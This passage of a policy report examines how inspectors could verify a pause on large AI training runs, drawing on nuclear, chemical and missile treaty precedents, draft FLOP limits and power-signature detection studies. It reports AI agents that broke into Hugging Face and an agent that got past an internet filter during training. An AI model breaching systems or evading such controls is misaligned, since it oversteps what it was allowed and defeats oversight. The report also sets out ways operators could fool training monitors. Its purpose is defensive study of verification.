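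Baker notes that the IAEA mostly used its standard methods in Iran but applied them to more places, including centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. The deal's one new method was a purchasing channel that required Iran to get UN approval to import nuclear equipment. Most of these measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. By May 2025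 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the breakout time was probably less than a week.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next month, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the damaged ones. That September, Iran agreed in Cairo to let inspectors into other sites, but it halted the arrangement after the UN reimposed sanctions, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

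In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier. It cannot verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, just short of weapons grade, or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If Iran enriched the 440.9 kg further, it could make as many as ten bombs. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

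In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. The agency insists that Iran cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*. Iran replies that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack it.

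Monitoring under the deal worked as intended while the parties kept to it. The first party to leave was the United States, which was not subject to inspections under the deal. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes, and both campaigns followed critical IAEA findings. Governments asked to declare their training clusters may be reluctant because the sites Iran declared were later bombed.

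### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model for inspecting private companies. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules according to the threat they pose and how much industry uses them. Phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, is on the least restricted schedule because manufacturers use it to make plastics. A company must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes.

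Before the pandemic, the convention's inspectors made about 240 industry visits a year, choosing from roughly 5,000 plants. At that rate, the average plant could expect a visit about once every twenty years. Data centers would have to be inspected far more often to catch a training run that lasts weeks or months.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or restricting where inspectors walk, but they must try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiate these rules and supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that don't join. They could also continue nearly all their business. AI developers would have less reason to cooperate with a pause that stopped them from training new models.

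The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The executive council can block a demand only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The government may still keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, though the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site. In that time, the operator of a secret cluster could stop a training run and delete the records, but would struggle to get 20,000 chips past inspectors at the gate.

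No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and at least 2024, even though the United States publicly accused Russia and Syria of violations. A government that requests one risks exposing its intelligence sources, being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and facing a request in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but no one can confirm this. The United States also weakened the right to inspect its own territory with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Getting governments to use a right to inspect anywhere would be much harder than writing it into an AI treaty.

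### Missile treaties and counting rules

The first American-Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, had no inspections, because the Soviet government feared espionage. Each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to hide its own. Later treaties added declarations and a yearly quota of inspections. They also made satellite counting easier by requiring each side to display certain missiles, for example by opening the roof of the building that housed them.

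Because satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, the START I treaty of 1991 gave each type of missile a fixed number. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, whatever was on it. An AI treaty could likewise count every chip at its full rated speed, whatever the owner says it is used for. This is simple to verify, but chips that only run finished models would also count toward a company's limit. New START, signed in 2010, replaced most of the fixed numbers with direct counts. Inspectors looked at the opened front of a missile and counted the objects under a soft cover that hid their design.

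The two countries also stationed about 30 monitors at the gates of each other's missile assembly plants, covering three plants in total. The monitors never went inside, but they checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors could do the same at the packaging plants that finish AI chips, though they would have to search much smaller loads.

These treaties did not last. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, but Russia kept the missile and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

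### From 19,000 centrifuges to 20 million chips

The 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count are about a thousand times the number of centrifuges Iran had in 2015. The IAEA's sampling formula suggests that sampling makes the larger number less of an obstacle. If a violator removed 20,000 chips from a declared stock of 20 million, inspectors would need to check only about 2,300, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

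Inspectors would need a complete list, prompt access to any chip on it, and a serial number or other mark that nobody could copy. If honest mistakes made 1% of the list's entries wrong, the sample would turn up about 23 false alarms. The method also finds only chips that someone declared and then moved, so it would have missed Iraq's programme.

The fast replacement of chips is a harder problem than the size of the stock. Iran's basic centrifuge was a 1970s design, whereas the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 alone will, by Epoch AI's forecast, have more computing power than the whole stock ChinaTalk counted. If inspectors lost track of chip production for a year, as they lost track of centrifuge production in Iran, uncounted chips could outnumber the counted ones. Fast replacement also helps enforcement, because chips lose value in storage, which gives their owners less reason to break the seals.

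AI chips are also worth far more to their owners than centrifuges were to Iran. Iran's enrichment plants had little commercial value, since Russia supplied the fuel for its one nuclear power station. At the rental price of $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would earn $4.9 billion a year. Sanctions relief was enough to persuade Iran to store its centrifuges, but it is hard to think of an outside incentive that would persuade the United States to store its chips.

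Baker adds that chips leave no physical evidence like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran. Inspecting a data centre could also expose valuable secrets, because a compromised monitoring device might copy a trained model. But Baker points out that states accepted cameras near secret centrifuge designs and foreign inspectors next to nuclear warheads. The risk of exposure is smaller in a shutdown, since the owner can remove the model before inspectors arrive.

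### The dispute over the analogy

Baker wrote the early case for the nuclear analogy mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He argues that verifying limits on large training runs could be no harder than the problems states have already overcome in nuclear arms control. States would first have to develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and set up a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. He roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA spent on verification in 2022, around $150 million, or less. The number of AI chips has grown greatly since then, but even ten times that sum would be small compared with what one large cluster earns.

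His advice to start small is less convincing for a pause. The IAEA approved its first safeguards, which covered small research reactors, in 1961, and it did not approve the Additional Protocol until 1997. If AI inspections also took 36 years to develop, almost every chip on the first inventory would be obsolete long before inspectors had the powers they needed.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, rejects the nuclear analogy, arguing that it raises expectations too high and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a good objection to modelling all AI regulation on the IAEA, since most uses of AI involve no rare equipment. It is a weaker objection to limiting large training clusters, because they do involve rare equipment. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in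 artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024) takes a middle position and finds the nuclear arms race most useful as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology.

Political motivation also differs. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that AI has had nothing like Hiroshima to demonstrate its dangers, but warns that the bombings alone did not persuade leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Baker gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis, seventeen years later.

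The analogy with nuclear inspections is weakest on which states accept them. Full IAEA safeguards apply to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to selected facilities and can withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A pause would need complete declarations from the United States and China above all. The missile treaties bound the United States and Russia equally, but China never joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent on this point because the United States and China are both members and let its inspectors into private plants.

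## What would an order to shut down training clusters have to say?

The Iran deal specified how many centrifuges could run at each site and where Iran had to put the rest. An order to shut down AI training would need similar detail. It would have to define the forbidden training and the clusters it covers, and specify what owners must do with their machines and half-trained models, and who pays. Several groups have drafted limits for such an order, and these differ by a factor of a thousand.

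### The limits in the published drafts

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 sets the strictest limits. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the published weights, but governments could still stop large clusters from improving those models.

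Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow a thousand times as much. The appendixes to his 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, uses the same two numbers, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

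*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth proposal, a "compute pause button". The comparison lists its ban threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the paper gives that number as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals. Koopmanschap also worked on the comparison, so the group probably intended 10²⁵.

| Draft | Bans training above | Supervises training above | Supervises clusters above | Caps speed at |
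|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for existing models) | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | No cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model (about 100,000 H100s) |

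A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any training run known by 2025, when the largest published estimate for a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's ban would have set the field back by prohibiting training at scales already reached, including that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits computation because developers can estimate it before training, but learn what a model can do only afterward, which may be too late. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and chose a low limit for that reason. It also expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and cites research that found the computation needed for a given capability falls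 about threefold a year. At that rate, the limit is less severe than it looks, because a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took.

MIRI's proposed limit on training compute is far below any threshold in current law. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers but still allow the training. Another commenter objected that a limit should depend on what governments can enforce. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, so its draft accepts weaker enforcement at that size to get a wider safety margin.

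Someone must be able to lower the limit, wherever it is first set. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit when benchmark tests show that a new model matches an older one with less computation.

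### How fast a cluster reaches the limit

The table shows how long a cluster needs to reach each limit, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. One row is for 758 H100s, the cluster size at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to restrict rented computing.

| H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
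| 758 | 4 days | 39 days | 13 months | 53 years | 106 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | 10 months |

Every time in the table would be 60% shorter if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and ran at 50% of peak speed. Scher and colleagues make these assumptions, and calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

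Nuclear inspectors try to visit often enough that a state couldn't turn stolen material into a bomb between visits. By that standard, a monthly visit would be enough for a cluster of 758 H100s under MIRI's limit, but not for one of 100,000, which could break the limit in about seven hours. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A cluster of more than about 58,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in that time. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours, and 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in 70.

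For large clusters, then, a strict limit requires inspectors or instruments permanently on site, or machines that can't start quickly. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to police, though it is far above the one MIRI considers safe. Even 100,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach it, so inspectors who came every three months would have several chances to detect the run.

### Which clusters, and which training?

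Owners could get around a limit on cluster size by splitting their clusters, so Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same task. Three servers with eight H100s each would count as a cluster if they were in one building, even if they weren't connected. The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, so that it covers chips like Nvidia's H20 that have slow arithmetic but plenty of memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to be affected.

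Defining training is harder. MIRI's draft covers any process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and later refinement, but leaves out prompting, which changes only the instructions a model receives. The draft applies its limits to each run separately, so a developer might improve an old model through a series of runs just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the series, but an order would be clearer if it applied the limit to their combined compute.

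*Keep the Future Human* adds together the computation used for a model's original training, any fine-tuning and data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's training counts too. This closes an obvious loophole, but inspectors would need a reliable history of every model. The total leaves out discarded trial models, so a developer could still use a lot of computation on experiments.

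Aguirre's plan begins with a US government request to stop runs above the limit, sent to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Read literally, the last category would miss most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The wording of the foreign direct product rule already covers such chips, and an order could reuse it.

An order would have to define its exceptions just as carefully. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body permit larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. They would include military and intelligence clusters in the treaty, but with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners.

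### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Two companies that paused some of their training in 2026 each defined for themselves what the pause covered. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic instead paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

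OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press took this to mean that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. But "with tool-use" may apply to the training as well as the inference. If so, OpenAI could have continued the long first stage of training, when a model learns from text without using tools.

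OpenAI also decided which models were its most capable, and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. None of these announcements set a limit in FLOP that an outsider could have checked.

The accounts of what stopped, and for how long, come from the two companies. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but investigating an incident doesn't confirm that a cluster has stopped training. In September, both companies promised to let in outside evaluators, who might be able to check a future pause.

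These pauses were responses to particular dangers, and a company may reasonably stop only the work that caused the problem. They are a poor model for a treaty because a rival could not tell whether the remaining work was harmless.

### From declaration to sealed machines

Scher and colleagues propose that a shutdown begin by giving each country 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would then update the register at least every 90 days.

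An order should freeze large training runs on the day it takes effect, without waiting for the register, even though nobody could verify the freeze at every site for several months. In 120 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, four hundred times MIRI's limit. MIRI's draft suggests an alternative timetable that starts with the largest sites, giving those above 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days. During the freeze, owners should not move, split up or destroy their chips without permission. The draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and treats broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

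The order would also have to cover model files. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. A complete copy includes the weights and a record of how the training software has been adjusting them. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone take up two terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a single drive. A developer with a complete copy saved nine-tenths of the way through a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could finish the rest in about 15 days on 100,000 H100s.

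An order could require the owner to encrypt the saved files and give inspectors part of the key. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, so the files would stay at the site. This protects the developer's secrets and lets training resume if the pause ends. But sealing one copy doesn't prove that there are no others, so inspectors can rely much more on their control of the chips than on the sealed files.

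Technicians would then disconnect the servers from one another. A single server with eight H100s would need ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the disconnected servers could do little together even if someone restored the power. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 such servers, and reconnecting them would take many people and be easy to see on camera.

Cutting the power is simpler, but some supply must stay on for fire protection, lighting and the inspectors' equipment, and the order should state how much. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts, so a site with 100,000 would use about 100. If the order allowed 1% of that, the owner could secretly run 1,000 chips and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors can use an electricity meter to confirm that most of a cluster is off, but they would still need to seal the equipment.

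The number of seals needed depends on where inspectors put them. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in use, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. If all of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were H100s in servers of eight, sealing each server would take 2.5 million seals. Sealing the power switches and doors and filming the rooms would be more practical. MIRI's draft requires continuous checks that the machines stay off, by inspectors on site or by other approved means. Permanent supervision of private sites has a precedent, since American regulators already station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

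Barnett and colleagues consider emergencies in which an AI system is running out of control or someone is using one for a large cyberattack. The operator would then have to disconnect the site and cut its power first, even if unsaved work is lost. Barnett and colleagues think this would be fairly straightforward while the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, the remaining options include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, and they are unsure whether even that would work.

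### Four degrees of shutdown

Governments need not switch everything off. The table compares four measures for a site with 100,000 H100s. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Main cost | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training but allow inference | Lost training, and the expense of monitoring | Minutes if software imposes the limit, days or weeks if workers must reconnect cables |
| Switch everything off | All income from the chips | Hours or days if the cables are still connected |
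| Move the chips to a central site | Transport, new buildings and power supply, and income lost during the move | Weeks or months |
| Destroy the chips | About $3.1 billion to replace them at 2025 prices | As long as it takes to make new ones |

Allowing inference is the least expensive option and the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues list ways to keep chips useful for inference but bad at training, such as slower connections between chips and lower processing speeds. These measures work less well against reinforcement learning, because a developer could keep generating attempts during the pause and use the results for training later. MIRI's draft allows inference where inspectors can reliably tell it from forbidden training, and otherwise requires owners to switch off the power.

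Moving chips makes sense mainly for small clusters. MIRI's draft would leave large data centres where they are, under private ownership, and bring smaller groups of chips into them. Owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers do. The receiving sites might have to build more capacity first. Once the chips were together, another country could more easily monitor them, and disable them if the owner's government broke the agreement.

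Destroying the hardware gives the most warning of a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments eliminated both the existing chips and the factories that make them. They still chose to preserve the chips because existing AI models are useful, accepting that a country could then restart training quickly.

The right choice also depends on how long the pause lasts. An AI chip is worth using for only a few years, and MIRI expects that a pause might have to last for decades. Storing chips for a year or two preserves most of the owner's investment, but after ten years they would be nearly worthless, and a government could still restart them. For a long pause, destroying chips that cannot safely run inference would cost little more than storing them and would be much safer.

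### What idle chips cost, and who pays

At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion. If they lose their value evenly over four years, leaving them idle wastes about $780 million a year, before counting the building and its staff. The lost income is larger. MIRI's estimate that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million implies a rental price of roughly $3.60 per H100 per hour, well below the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024. Even at the lower price, the cluster would earn about $3.1 billion a year, as much as the chips cost to buy. Leaving it idle would save only about $70 million a year in electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour.

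The same calculation for all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world gives a loss of about $160 billion a year from chips ageing alone. This figure is probably too high, since newer chips cost less for the same computing speed. It also applies only if every chip stops. If training clusters could switch to inference, their owners would keep part of their income, though the extra supply would push rental prices down.

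Under a simple ban, the owners would bear these costs, and some would pass them on to lenders and customers. Scher and colleagues point to the Fifth Amendment as one way of sharing them in the United States, since it requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. That clearly applies if officials seize the chips. If officials only forbid the owner to use them, a court might decide that the owner is due less, or nothing. MIRI's draft would make the United States and China pay for the inspectors, but it sets up no international fund to compensate owners. Companies that expected to lose their chips without payment would have a strong reason to hide some of them, so a government that wanted a complete register of chips would be wise to promise compensation before opening it.

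## How could inspectors tell what a running cluster is doing?

If a pause lets companies keep running existing models, most clusters will stay switched on, so inspectors can't tell whether an operator is complying just by checking that its cluster is drawing electricity. They have to establish that the operator did the work it declared and that the chips did nothing else. They could examine the chips' memory or the data passing between chips, which gives precise answers but risks exposing the operator's secrets. Or they could monitor the cluster from outside, for example by measuring its power use, which reveals less of the operator's private information but provides weaker evidence.

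### Snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much later work builds on. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model in its memory, and that piece changes at every step. It contains millions of numbers or more, so it is practically unique to the run that produced it and can serve as a fingerprint. The scheme has four steps:

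1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in control software pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if any of those weights changed, and keeps the hash where the operator cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings of the run, and copies of the whole model saved along the way.
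3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. Inspectors test the transcript and work out how large the run was.

The snapshots have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

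Inspectors don't need to check every chip, since one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough. If q is the share of chips that took part in the run and w is the chance that a participating chip recorded a snapshot of it, the number of chips they must check to catch the run with probability p is:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × w)

Suppose a state has a million H100s and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A snapshot from before the limit proves nothing, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. If the second 10²⁵ FLOP takes 30 days, it needs about 3,900 H100s at full speed, or 0.39% of the stock. (Full speed is the hardest case for inspectors, because the run then uses the fewest chips.) With a snapshot every ten days on average, each of those chips has a 95% chance of recording at least one. For a 90% chance of detection,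 inspectors must check:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0039 × 0.95) ≈ 620 chips.

The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s in the forbidden run | Monthly checks for 90% detection | Monthly checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 61 | 122 |

A violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors draw a new sample every month.

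Inspectors would have to check more chips if the world had more of them or if the limit on training runs were lower. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run anywhere would take about 150,000 chip checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would require 150 inspectors, about half as many as the IAEA had in 2021. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require 1,500 inspectors.

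Snapshots also work for inference, where the check is simpler because a finished model's weights don't change. Every snapshot from a chip that only runs models should match a model the operator has declared.

The scheme depends on control software that the operator cannot replace, and Shavit warned that many chips already sold lack the security features for this. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the software cannot easily recognise. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging at first and press owners to reduce the number of exempt chips over time. This would be risky under a pause, because if the state in the example exempted a tenth of its chips, those 100,000 H100s could perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in three days.

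### Re-running declared work

To test a transcript, inspectors repeat a few short segments of the training. They take one saved copy of the model, feed it the data the transcript lists next, and compare the result with the following saved copy. The two should be very close but won't be identical, because small differences in how hardware does arithmetic build up. If 5% of the segments were false, a random sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of including at least one.

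A false segment might still pass the test. Researchers have already forged transcripts that passed early versions of it, and a developer hiding a forbidden run has advantages they lacked, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use as much computation on the forgery as on the training.

Shavit suggests several defences. Rules could require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. This would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Rules could also require the developer to submit a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working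 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, still lists detecting forgeries among the problems to solve.

Inspectors could also re-run inference by giving the declared model the same prompts and comparing its answers with the original ones. The operator would have to store its customers' conversations for this, which many customers would dislike.

Re-running declared work confirms that it happened but can't detect work the operator left out. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. Hidden work should make the declared jobs look too slow, or the power use too high. But if inspectors could account for a cluster of 100,000 H100s only to within 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁵ in two months.

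### Tapping the network or narrowing it

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Chips that train a model together exchange updates to the weights at every step, while chips that serve customers mostly receive prompts and send back text. A tap can therefore detect hidden training directly, but it also collects some of the operator's most valuable data. Baker and colleagues say that some taps could be fitted to existing clusters, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips. When they wrote, nobody had worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

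Inspectors could instead make the connections between groups of chips too slow for large-scale training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a large model, because it has enough memory and text takes up very little bandwidth.

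If the outside link carries one gigabit a second, a group that produces 100,000 words a second would use less than 1% of it. But if several groups were training a model with a trillion weights, each might have to send about two terabytes of updates after every step, which would take 4.4 hours. Over a run of 10,000 steps, communication would take five years.

Inspectors using this method would learn nothing about the operator's code or models. Scher and Thiergart think that small changes to existing technology would make it usable. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep watching them. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication. If the groups exchanged updates only once every hundred steps, the five years would shrink to under three weeks, though the model might learn less from each step.

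The right group size also depends on the limit. At 40% of peak speed, it would take 128 H100s more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on their own, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's lower limit would therefore require smaller groups, and the largest models might not fit in them.

### What power use gives away

During training, chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange updates. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, a pattern that inference lacks. Four studies published between June and November 2026 tried to recognise training from such signals.

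In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and trained software to classify the work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

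Both of these studies taught the software to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which also used one H200, instead taught the software to recognise only the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the once-a-second cycle in simulated data on the power use of a whole data centre.

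| Study | Result for undisguised training | Result for disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of all jobs classified correctly | 43–87% for the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | At least 99% for three methods of disguise, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected | All 188 episodes hidden among inference detected |
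| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day for the best disguise |

Disguising training makes it much less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. Detection also improved when researchers knew what to look for. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searched for the brief dip in power when a chip updates its weights, and then caught the disguise that was hardest to detect at least 98% of the time.

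Each study still leaves out something inspectors would face. Rahman and Tajdari relied on readings that pass through the operator's software, which could falsify them unless the chips had tamper-proof reporting. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem, but they tested it on only one chip. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. His software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

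Kimpson also found that an operator could undermine his method by training secretly while inspectors record the declared work, which they have to do on the operator's chips. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, his software stopped detecting the best-hidden training. It still recognised ordinary training and raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector who checked only those two things would think it was working. Someone the inspectors trust would have to watch the operator's machines throughout the recording. The recordings also need to cover several days, because recordings of the same work differ noticeably from day to day.

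A meter for the whole site would be far easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that it would need only two readings a second. Their 87% detection rate allows one false alarm per thousand tests, so a site tested daily would have a false alarm about every three years. These figures are the most promising of the four studies, but also the least certain until someone repeats the work at a real data centre. The meter detects a regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar cycle could also set it off.

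### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because much of its computation is inference, in which the model attempts tasks. The attempts and weight updates can also run on different chips. A probe on a chip generating attempts would correctly report inference, even though the chip was helping to train a model.

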